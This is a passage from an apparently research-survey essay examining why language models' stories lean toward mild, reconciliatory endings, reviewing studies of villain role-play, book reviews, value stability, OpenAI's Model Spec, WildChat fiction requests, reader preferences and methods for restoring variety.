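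The stalling may also come from the set-up. The actors' prompt says that "Caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" when they suit the character, and forbids drama for its own sake. The researchers didn't test a version without this advice or one with human players. Five people improvising without a director, each pursuing their own character's interests, might also talk until the time ran out because, unlike an author, they wouldn't know where the story was going.

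Removing the personas from the whole story, which the researchers tried only with GPT-5.5, left the central conflicts even less settled. Of the 40 replays, 27 came to a standstill and none ended with a goal achieved. The personas therefore aren't what holds the characters back, but the simulation's rules still could be.

### Playing villains

If tuned models lean towards decency, villains should be the characters they play worst. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters taken from 325 scenes in existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a profile and a scene. A language model then listed every inconsistency between the performance and the profile, with a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

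$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where *D* is the total severity, $D_m$ is the single worst lapse and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The failures follow the pattern we would expect from a moral leaning. Most of the drop in performance occurs between flawed people and egoists, so selfishness seems to be more of an obstacle than outright malice. But the drop isn't large. In performances of equal length, paragons and villains differ by at most 1.2 points of severity, or about one minor slip per character. There were no human actors for comparison, and villains may just be harder to play.

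Yi and colleagues argue that models fail at precisely the traits that safety training discourages, but their figures only partly support this. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the highest penalties of the traits they single out. However, loyalty, which models aren't trained to avoid, drew a higher penalty than cruelty among both egoists and villains. Kate from *East of Eden* and Lilith from *City of Glass* also have nearly the same list of traits (both are malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative), yet Kate was among the worst-played villains and Lilith among the best.

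One of their examples also complicates the idea that models avoid conflict. In the original scene, a scheming queen tries to seduce a paranoid king so that he will let her into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which she insults him and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". Its version is more openly hostile than the original and less deceitful. Training a model to be honest may well make liars harder for it to play than bullies. The ANIMASK labels can't show this difference, because they count both force and deception as crossing a line.

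Yi and colleagues infer that safety tuning is the cause, partly because Claude models, known for strong safety training, did worse as villains than their general chat rankings would suggest. But they didn't measure how much safety training each model had had, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than any Claude model. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, ran the more direct test. They first found that five open models all played immoral characters worse than moral ones, while it made little difference whether a character was famous or newly invented. They then compared a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model after SFT with the same model after DPO, in scenes with three characters each:

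| | Moral, after SFT | Immoral, after SFT | Moral, after DPO | Immoral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Average of three ratings | 19.7 | 15.4 | 25.4 | 17.8 |

Preference tuning with DPO improved the scenes overall, including those dominated by immoral characters, but it cut the fidelity of the immoral characters by almost half. Before DPO, the gap in fidelity between them and other characters was too small to distinguish from chance. The later RLVR stage did not close the average gap. This is the best evidence that preference tuning itself makes the portrayal of villains less faithful, at least in one model. In a separate analysis of all five models, the portrayal of personality traits such as extraversion stayed fairly faithful as the number of immoral characters rose, while the portrayal of goals and morals worsened most.

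This doesn't mean that anyone preferred milder villains. Many of the preferred answers in Olmo's training data came from a strong model. If that model happened to play gentler villains than the weak model it was compared with, DPO could have trained Olmo to do the same, much as it trained a related model to give in to users.

In other role-play tests, models make a decision instead of performing a part. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's interests conflict with conventional morality. In one, a trade compliance officer could delay an urgent shipment by reporting a minor problem. Twelve of the models chose morality more often than the role's interests. The share of decisions that favored the role ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and was 25% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.1.

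Some of these moral choices may be faithful role-play. GPT-4o invented the role's values to oppose the moral ones, but a compliance officer who reports a violation is still in character. The difference between OpenAI's two models is more informative because both faced the same dilemmas. It suggests that a developer's choices can greatly change how strongly a model leans toward the moral option.

### Book reviews and fruit baskets

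Role-play is still fiction, so a habit that survives there could be a storytelling convention. Book reviews provide a test outside fiction. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared human reviews of 742 books on Goodreads with reviews by several models, using up to ten reviews per book from each source. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table shows how many books had an average score above 0.95, which with ten reviews means that all ten were positive.

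| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after RLHF) | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, told to write as a particular person | 58.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The measure exaggerates the change. If each review is positive with probability *p*, independently of the others, all ten are positive with probability $p^{10}$. A rise from 5.9% to 82.1% then requires *p* to rise only from about 75% to 98%. That is still a large shift, and the base model's closeness to the human figure suggests that it came after pretraining. Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to RLHF, which is less certain. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were built from the same base model by different developers using different data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

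Telling a model to write as a particular person is a mild version of the persona test, and the praise partly persisted under it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still praised 98% to 99% of books. Llama 2 Chat's reviews also said less than the human ones about a group of topics that included robbing and killing. However, all these models are several years old, and uniform praise is a different tendency from low conflict, which appeared in Olmo's stories without extra cheer. A model that had learned not to find fault would produce neither harsh reviews nor angry characters, but the same model would have to show both uniform praise and low conflict before this could count as evidence.

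*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 30 small tasks that someone might give an assistant, such as buying fruit or sorting emails. The requests did not mention values. In 2024, six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic did each task 100 times, and 100 Americans did each task once. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people.

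A few results resemble the habits in fiction. When asked to list the gender options for a survey, five of the six models typically offered six or more, while people offered four. This fits the pattern of inclusion visible in a single answer. Every model always paid extra for a retailer that didn't sell customers' data, compared with 70% of people. Some models also gave high priority to an email about catching up over coffee, which no human participant did.

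Other results point the opposite way. If a model's stories about small-town festivals reflected a general attachment to local communities, it should also choose to buy fruit from a farmers' market for $50 rather than elsewhere for $45. People chose the farmers' market 76% of the time and Claude always did, but none of the other five models did so more than 5% of the time. Those five included GPT-4o, the larger version of the model that wrote the festival stories, so such an attachment doesn't seem to explain the plots.

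The models also disagreed with one another on 27 of the 30 tasks. When dividing students into two study groups, GPT-4o mixed strong and weak students, as people did, while the other five models usually separated them. A shared set of tuned values should have produced more agreement. But none of the tasks involved a quarrel, so the study can't show whether a model that reconciles its characters also urges its users to make peace. Researchers could test this by describing the same two estranged sisters to a model twice, once as characters in a story and once as members of the user's own family.

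### Does the wording decide the answer?

All of this assumes that a model has leanings stable enough to detect, and critics argue that its apparent values depend on how researchers ask. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews tests in which rephrasing a political statement reversed some models' verdicts. Larger models were more consistent, but rephrasing still affected them. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's economic score on a standard political questionnaire differed by 2.1 points between two languages, and that the difference disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions.

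The everyday tasks have a similar weakness. Arunasalam and colleagues found that paraphrasing the request usually changed little, but reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices. In the tasks with listed options, part of what looks like a preference may be a habit of picking a certain position in the list.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious version of the objection. The study had five models make the same choices both with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One set of questions asked which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30. A preference can therefore pass the usual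 check of rewording the question and still depend on the kind of text the model is writing. Fiction is another kind of text, so a preference found in a model's stories may not appear in its other writing.

The same study also contains evidence for stability. When the models ranked 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and nuclear war, the rankings from different writing tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. The overall order changed little, although 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also estimated a utility for each outcome and calculated how many units of one the model would trade for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.5 times the lowest. Comparing only the extremes somewhat exaggerates the instability. Between two tasks, the rates typically differed by a factor of about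 1.55.

According to Trhlik and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues had earlier argued from similar choices by 23 models that coherent values emerge as models grow, and found that this coherence persisted under translation and rewording. The two findings are compatible if models have firm broad priorities but unsettled finer ones. A model can rank saving a life above receiving money in every kind of text, while its choice between two lives depends on the task. Whether a daughter should forgive her father seems closer to the choice between two lives, so a model's answer may well differ between a short story and a letter of advice.

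Some of the best replies to the critics come from tests that ask models for decisions instead of opinions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording of the prompt, while their decisions in concrete scenarios hardly changed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decide medical cases in which values conflict. Repeating a case changed the decision 3% of the time, and paraphrasing the phrases that expressed the values changed it less than 9% of the time, even when most of the words were different. Reversing the meaning of those phrases changed the decision far more often, which shows that the models were responding to the meaning and not to the particular words.

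These results make it reasonable to look for values in thousands of story endings, since endings are also decisions rather than self-descriptions, but they don't guarantee that every value is equally stable. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models apply a psychologist's list of ten basic values to various scenarios, using differently worded prompts. Answers about benevolence, the value on the list closest to forgiveness and reconciliation, varied more with the context than answers about tradition, which were relatively consistent.

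## What developers, users and readers ask of fiction

A model could favour reconciliation in every kind of test even if nobody had asked for it. The evidence of what people ask for comes from developers' published rules, records of what users typed, and readers' votes on machine-written prose in blind comparisons. Nobody collected this evidence to study endings, so it bears on them only indirectly, but it weakens some claims about who wants these habits.

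### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) contains several rules that bear on fiction and ranks them by how easily someone can override them.

| Rule | What OpenAI asks for | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Be creative | surprise, some risk, nothing generic | context alone |
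| Be warm | kindness and humor without being saccharine | context alone |
| Be rationally optimistic | a hopeful attitude without sugar-coating | an explicit instruction |
| Love humanity | care for human well-being | an explicit instruction |
| Don't respond with erotica or gore | neither, except in suitable contexts such as artistic ones | only OpenAI |

OpenAI asks for originality, which is nearly the opposite of what researchers have found. In entertainment and artistic collaboration, the model should aim for "delightful surprise" and take risks, "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". By that rule, gpt-4o-mini's reuse of one festival plot for both America and Ghana is a failure of alignment, although the model is older than this version of the document. But the rule concerns one user reading one answer, so the plot may well satisfy it by delighting someone who has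 not seen it before.

The rules about the assistant's manner are a more plausible source of the gentle endings. The assistant should be "generally hopeful and positive" and leave users "energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling". OpenAI adds that optimism doesn't require a cheerful spin, and these rules apply to how the assistant talks to users, not to what happens to its characters. But a manner that a model learned for conversation could spread to its fiction.

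In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, someone complains that their parents have grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved answer agrees that this feels harsh, predicts that it will become "a funny footnote later", and asks how to make the extra time indoors less unbearable. OpenAI likes this answer because it validates the user's feelings without undermining the parents' rules. One of the rejected answers suggests sneaking out of the window. The approved answer is sensible advice, but as a plot it would be an acceptance ending, since the rule stands and the teenager comes to terms with it. Models may carry this pattern over into stories. That is only a guess, but it would explain why they favor acceptance endings even if nobody had judged a story.

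OpenAI's rules on dark material limit how explicit a story may be, but not how it ends. Murder, betrayal and despair are allowed. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to prefer "safe completion", which means fulfilling as much of a request as the rules permit instead of refusing it. If a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, the model should write a tamer one. This trains it to make stories milder than the user wanted, and it might then do the same where no rule applies. In another example, a user asks for a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher. The approved answer is to refuse and offer a story about the "psychological, ethical, and legal consequences" instead. Here OpenAI does steer fiction towards a moral, but only after a request the model must refuse.

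OpenAI also says that responses should never be preachy, and it rejects a sample answer that responds to a request for racist jokes by suggesting a celebration of diversity instead. This rule is about refusals, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it covers narrators, but it still makes it hard to argue that the company wanted the explanatory narrators common in model stories.

None of these rules requires a happy ending, an unhappy one or a reconciliation. The closest match to the festival plot is a section on respecting real-world ties, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, is meant to support people's connection to the wider world. It concerns lonely users, not lonely characters, and OpenAI added it in October 2025, too late to explain gpt-4o-mini's stories. The first version of the document, from May 2024, is nearer in date and lists "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage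 hate" among the default behaviors. Both a story about a festival that reunites a town and a tragedy about a town that drives someone out would fit that rule.

Later revisions don't seem to have changed this. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenage users, under which the model should refuse violent or sexualized immersive role-play with them. The August 2026 revision mostly concerns teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in questions, and honesty about what the model can do. Neither summary of changes mentions how stories should end.

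Published rules are an imperfect record of what a company wants. OpenAI says that the public version of its rules may leave out details and that its models don't yet fully follow it. One small sign that the rule on creativity may affect its models' fiction is that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, leaves reconciliations incomplete unusually often for a model. We'd expect this if OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the predictable option, but many other differences between the companies could also explain it.

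### What users type

People reveal more about demand when they use a chatbot for their own purposes than when they answer a researcher's questions. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a dataset the Allen Institute for AI collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Anyone could use GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 for free, without an account, if they agreed to have their chats published.

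An OpenAI model used the first three exchanges of each conversation to classify whether the user was asking for fiction. The definition of fiction was broad and included role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. The researchers checked the model's labels against 300 conversations they had labeled by hand. In that sample, 97% of the conversations the model labeled as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction conversations.

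By this count, 195,271 conversations, or 34%, involved fiction. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, so fiction is an occasional interest for most of the estimated 10,082 users. A developer who wants to give users what they want has to decide whether to count conversations or people, and that choice almost completely changes whose preferences the developer follows.

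Over several months, WildChat's most prolific user started nearly the same scene from *Doki Doki Literature Club* thousands of times. In it, Natsuki goes into labor in the school clubroom while Monika, Sayori and Yuri try to help. The same four characters dominated an intermediate set of Olmo's chat data. The same institute made both Olmo and WildChat, so this user's requests may well be the reason.

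Other heavy users also repeated themselves. Gupta and colleagues grouped each user's nearly identical opening prompts into clusters and calculated

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of clusters}}{\text{number of fiction conversations}}$$

Someone who sends 100 prompts that fall into 15 clusters therefore has a rate of 85%. The rate was 85% for the ten most prolific users, 69% for the top 2%, and 42% for the average user with at least two fiction conversations. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and 27% was sexually explicit. The 27% figure is probably too low, because the classifier missed about three in ten of the explicit conversations in the hand-labeled sample.

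Gupta and colleagues use these patterns to criticise research that marks model stories down for being predictable. Readers of romance and erotica often want a formula, so a predictable story may be what the user wants. This is a fair objection to treating variety as good in itself, but it is a weaker defence of the festival plot, because these users chose their formulas, while the festival appeared in stories requested by people who had only named a country.

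### What the chats can't show about endings

Gupta and colleagues list happy endings among the tropes that users often request, along with romance, time travel and vampires, but they don't count them. Their examples are mixed. One user kept returning to Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage and whose companion discovers that his own father is a murderer. Stopping the marriage is close to the opposite of a reconciliation plot, although the user also had the two travelers fall in love and start a family. Another user asked for a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which two of the heroes turn out to be evil, sadistic and devoted to each other, and GPT-4 wrote it.

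These users left much less to the model than researchers usually do. The median opening prompt was 103 words long, whereas Hamilton and Mimno sent requests such as "Write a story". When the user has already decided who marries whom, the model's defaults have less effect on the plot. But the median is calculated across conversations, not users, so it mostly reflects heavy users. People who ask for one story a year may type much less and get a default story, such as one about a lighthouse.

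The Natsuki scene is one case where the model chose the ending. The prompt breaks off mid-sentence during the emergency. In the published example, GPT-3.5 has her friends call an ambulance, the paramedics arrive, and Natsuki gives birth to a healthy girl. The user then kept asking for more, which could mean that they loved this ending or that they were never satisfied with it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the user would run the same prompt many times and then paste part of one reply into the next prompt, apparently having found a version worth continuing. Even then, the user may have liked something other than the ending, such as a line of dialogue.

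A chat log also contains only the stories that the model wrote. If GPT-3.5 saved every mother and child, we can't tell from the log whether the user would have preferred a death. People who wanted bleak fiction may have tried the chatbot once and given up, which would make the remaining users look happier with its endings than the public is. WildChat's users found the chatbots on a website for machine learning developers, and nobody knows their ages or why they wanted the stories.

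The most enthusiastic users praise the control they have over the story. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who felt addicted to AI story generators and described steering scenes "towards the outcomes I specifically want". A model that follows such instructions well would satisfy this user whether its default ending was happy or sad.

### What readers choose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested which prose readers prefer when they don't know who wrote it. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account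 of what the new excerpt should contain. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model. For each pair they chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style, making 10,920 judgments in all. The writers never judged their own work.

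Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the votes behind them. The figures fit a calculation that divides the odds of the AI excerpt winning by the odds of the human excerpt winning. If AI excerpts win a share *p* of the comparisons, that gives

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For example, a ratio of 5.42 means that the AI excerpt won 70% of the time, which matches the probability the researchers give elsewhere. The table shows all results as the AI excerpts' share of wins, with the figures for the prompted models converted from odds ratios using this formula.

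| Judges | Prompted models, style | Prompted models, quality | Fine-tuned model, style | Fine-tuned model, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human excerpts over those of the prompted models, though the vote margin was less than three to one. That is still a clear preference, but general readers leaned toward the models' excerpts on quality. In a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 participants, a much larger but less controlled comparison, 54% of readers preferred the AI passages.

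The general readers hardly agreed on the quality of the prompted models' excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. So their 57% doesn't reflect a shared taste for machine prose. Most of them may have been close to indifferent, or they may have liked different things.

Preference tuning could still turn such a weak majority into a strong tendency. Suppose half of a model's stories resemble the prompted models' and half resemble the human writers'. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, tuning on the general readers' votes would raise the share resembling the prompted models' to about 95%, while tuning on the trained writers' votes would reduce it to almost zero. Real training is messier, but the choice of raters could matter more than anything a company says about creativity in its published rules.

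This doesn't mean a company should hire only trained writers. The ones in this study had come through similar programs and had written the competing excerpts themselves, so they may have been rewarding the kind of prose those programs teach. They also liked an excerpt less the more confidently a detection program identified it as AI-written, and clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about a quarter of that effect. General readers didn't penalize such excerpts, as expected from raters' liking for familiar text.

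After fine-tuning, the detection program identified only 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%, and the trained writers, like the public, preferred the AI excerpts to the human writers'. The trained writers had therefore been objecting to habits of the standard models that more training on examples could remove. The two groups disagreed mainly about how bad the standard models' prose was, which makes their dispute look smaller than it did at first.

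The experiment provides little evidence about endings, because people and models were both told what had to happen. Readers who voted for the AI excerpt may have done so because they liked its sentences. Professional writers also object to what happens in AI stories. Vauhini Vara, a novelist whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, contrasts ChatGPT's upbeat voice with good fiction, in which "great endings aren't upbeat". Her claim is about great endings rather than typical ones, and most of the films that Tian and colleagues collected end well for the protagonist.

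To learn what readers want from an ending, researchers could give them two versions of a story that differ only in the last scene, with both endings equally common in fiction and equally well written. The readers should include people who read one story a month and people who read one a day, because how often people read may affect their answers even when their tastes are the same.

### Why a better story for each reader can mean less variety

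A reader experiences the first story with a festival in it differently from the tenth. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from an AI raised readers' ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more alike. Both can happen because readers rate each story on its own, and the similarity shows only when the stories are compared.

An invented example shows how this can leave readers worse off. Suppose that human writers spread their stories evenly over ten plots, and that a reader who meets a plot for the first time gives the story 6 out of 10. Writers then start using an AI. The prose improves, so a new plot now earns a 7, but 91% of the stories are about a festival and each of the other nine plots gets 1%. In both cases, a plot that the reader has met before earns only a 2. If plot *k* makes up a share $p_k$ of all stories, someone who reads *n* stories at random can expect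 to meet

$$\sum_k \left[1-(1-p_k)^n\right]$$

different plots.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first story | 6 | 7 |
| Total score of two stories | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Different plots in ten stories | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Total score of ten stories | 46 | 29 |

Anyone who compares a single story from each column will choose the one written with AI, and that is the right choice for a person who reads only one story. But a thousand such votes would train a model to write festivals, even though every voter who went on to read more stories would have been better off with the human writers. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't close this gap between revealed and informed preference, but asking raters to compare two sets of ten stories would.

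The size of the loss depends on how much readers mind repetition, and some of WildChat's users plainly don't. Somebody who starts the Natsuki scene for the thousandth time isn't giving it a 2. Their habits also affect overall variety differently from a model's defaults. Let *Y* be any measurable feature of a story, such as how happily it ends on a numerical scale, and let *R* be the reader who asked for it. Then

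$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]\big)$$

The first term is the variety within one reader's stories, and the second is the difference between different readers' stories. If one person reads only about Natsuki and another only about Meredith Lexington, the first term is small but the second can be large, so fiction as a whole may stay varied even though each person keeps reading the same thing. A model's default ending reduces both terms, because it gives readers who ask for quite different premises the same last scene.

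Gupta and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that stories written for one person will leave people with no books in common to talk about. Both could happen at once, because two users' stories might share no characters, settings or premises and still end with the same reconciliation.

Each reader sees only their own stories, so no reader can ask for stories that vary more from one reader to the next. The developer can see everyone's stories, and would have to measure how much they vary between users before it could train a model to increase that variation.

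## Matching the variety of human fiction, and attempts to restore it

A developer that measured how much its model's stories vary would still have to decide how much they should vary. One option is calibration, which means matching how often a chosen group of people writes each kind of story. For example, if human writers ended their stories happily 55% of the time for a given prompt and a model did so 95% of the time (both figures are invented), the model would be miscalibrated by 40 percentage points.

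One story hardly reveals this, because a happy ending is only 1.7 times as likely from the model as from a human writer. A run of stories reveals much more. If each ending is independent of the others, the chance that 20 stories all end happily is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\% \qquad\qquad 0.55^{20} \approx 0.0006\%$$

The model will produce such a run about one time in three. Human writers will produce one about once in 156,000 attempts.

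The gap in happy endings is different from a gap in variety, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines using collisions, cases where two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the example, two human endings match 50.5% of the time ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2$) and two of the model's match 90.5% of the time. But a model that wrote 45% happy endings would have the same collision rate as humans despite favoring unhappy endings, so a study of values has to count happy endings directly.

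### Happy compared with whom?

The 55% is an average over human writers in general, but a different group could be used. The table compares the model's 95% with different reference groups, again using invented figures.

| Reference group | Happy endings | Model's gap | Chance of 20 happy endings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary magazines | 35% | 60 points | under one in a billion |
| Amateur sites | 70% | 25 points | about one in 1,250 |
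| The users who sent the prompt | 90% | 5 points | about one in 8 |

The users' figure here refers to the endings they would choose if asked. The model's endings nearly match those choices, even though they are far from matching the magazines. In Tian and colleagues' real comparison of film plots, GPT-4's gap was about 23 points, though a different sample of films would have given a different gap.

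The choice of which human writers to compare a model with matters less for finding out what training did. If happy endings rise from 60% to 95% between two versions of one model, the rise is 35 percentage points regardless of the reference group. The reference group only affects whether we judge that rise to be a correction or a distortion.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism for a model to aim for. Distributional pluralism means matching a population's proportions. Steerable pluralism means following whatever perspective the user specifies. Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable, means presenting every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.

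A chatbot can cover the range of views on a disputed question by summarising several of them in one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so directly. Fiction is harder, because a story in which a daughter both forgives her father and refuses to is usually confusing. An uneasy truce would be a third ending rather than a summary of the other two. A model could cover the range of endings only by writing several stories, or by offering several outlines and letting the user pick.

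Fiction seems to call for a combination of approaches. When a user specifies an ending, the model should write it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steering, so a model that knew a user's tastes could follow those too. When the user leaves the ending open and wants only one story, the model has to choose from the range of reasonable endings, and something has to determine how often it chooses each one. Matching the proportions in human fiction is an obvious option, but it has a serious drawback.

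Nobody wants a model to write cruel caricatures as often as the popular fiction of 1900 did. Sorensen and colleagues' suggested remedy is to define a window of reasonable answers and match proportions only inside it. If *W* is the window and $P_H$ the human probabilities, the target becomes

$$P_W(y \mid x) = \frac{P_H(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in W} P_H(y' \mid x)} \qquad \text{for } y \in W$$

and zero for everything outside it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 human stories depend on a demeaning stereotype and that all ten end unhappily. Leaving them out raises the target for happy endings from 55% to 61%. To justify 95%, the window would have to exclude about 42 of the 45 unhappy stories. The objection to copying cruelty therefore supports a modest shift, and it can't explain why unhappy endings should almost disappear. Many tragedies also depict cruelty without recommending it, so a sensible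 window would keep them.

The window works less well for stereotypes about who does what, because these lie in the proportions across many stories. No single story about a male engineer is unreasonable, so a filter that examines one story at a time would pass them all, even if every engineer in the collection were a man. GPT-4 made the creator of an artificial person a woman far more often than Beguš's human writers did, and many people would welcome that departure from human practice. Somebody has to choose the proportions for casting deliberately, and a developer that does so is openly putting its values into the model. A developer can do the same less openly with endings, if the people who set the window consider an unforgiving daughter unreasonable.

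### Asking for a different story

Attempts to restore variety also provide evidence about what removed it. If a new prompt is enough to bring the variety back, the model was still able to write the missing stories. If only retraining works, what the retraining changed is a clue to the cause.

The simplest remedy is to ask models for something different. Thennal and Hatzel had the models in each group take turns writing. Each model saw every earlier story for the prompt, including those by the other models, and was told to write one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike but still resembled other models' stories far more than human ones. The researchers measured similarity with a small model trained to judge which of two stories was closer to a third, and it agreed with human judges 77% of the time. They didn't report how the instruction affected quality.

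They also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often as it is raised. Only the small Olmo model that had been through SFT, but not preference tuning, responded much, while the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning hardly changed. The SFT version's own second story won 99.2% of the comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. Even the SFT version's stories rarely came closer to the human ones.

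Temperature is a poor tool for changing endings. If it acted directly on the choice between a happy and an unhappy ending, cutting the share of happy endings from 95% to 55% would take a temperature of about 15. Because it acts on every word, the text would turn to nonsense at a much lower temperature.

Some of the narrowing may come from the chat format itself. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers used to separate turns in a chat significantly constrain what a tuned model writes, including when it completes stories. The effect persisted at high temperatures. These markers have no moral content, so any narrowing they cause doesn't reflect a judgment about how stories should end.

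### Asking for the odds

Verbalized Sampling tries to get more varied answers by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers at once, each with a probability, and tell it to sample from the full distribution or only from unlikely answers. They reason that a model tends to give the most typical reply to a request, so asking for one story produces the most typical story, while asking for a distribution produces a range of stories. When the model was asked for US states, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities came close to how often each state's name appears in a public pretraining corpus. Nobody has made the same check for the endings of stories.

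In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by how far apart the embeddings of the answers were. Human raters saw a smaller change in stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06, while pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01. Asking for a list of jokes without probabilities worked nearly as well, but a list of stories scored only 2.76, so the probabilities seem to matter for stories.

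The basic version lowered quality somewhat, as judged by a Claude model, and lowered it more in smaller models. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or continues over several turns, raised quality in larger models.

The most useful evidence about the cause comes from poems by Tulu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With an ordinary request, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed near 30% throughout. DPO had therefore made the ordinary poem much more predictable, but the model could still write many others. This fits a change in the model's default behavior better than a loss of ability, though Verbalized Sampling didn't recover the base model's full range.

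It is less clear whether the endings changed. Given the opening "Without a goodbye," a model answering ordinary requests wrote three stories in which Elara has vanished and Liam looks at her cold side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one story about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. The premises clearly differ, but the published excerpts stop soon after they begin and the researchers didn't classify endings, so all of these stories may end with the characters learning to accept their loss.

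### Keeping the stories, changing the telling

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) propose a more drastic remedy, which changes what a model learns from its example answers. They started by measuring the loss of variety in stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including location, genre and narrative structure. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the reverse was generally true. Having the post-trained models brainstorm ideas first, or write many stories in one conversation, didn't close the gap with the base models.

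The researchers think the cause is that SFT teaches two things at once: which stories to tell and how to tell them. Let *z* stand for a story's content, such as its topic and events. They want a model that follows

$$P(y \mid x) = \int R(z \mid x)\, Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)\, dz$$

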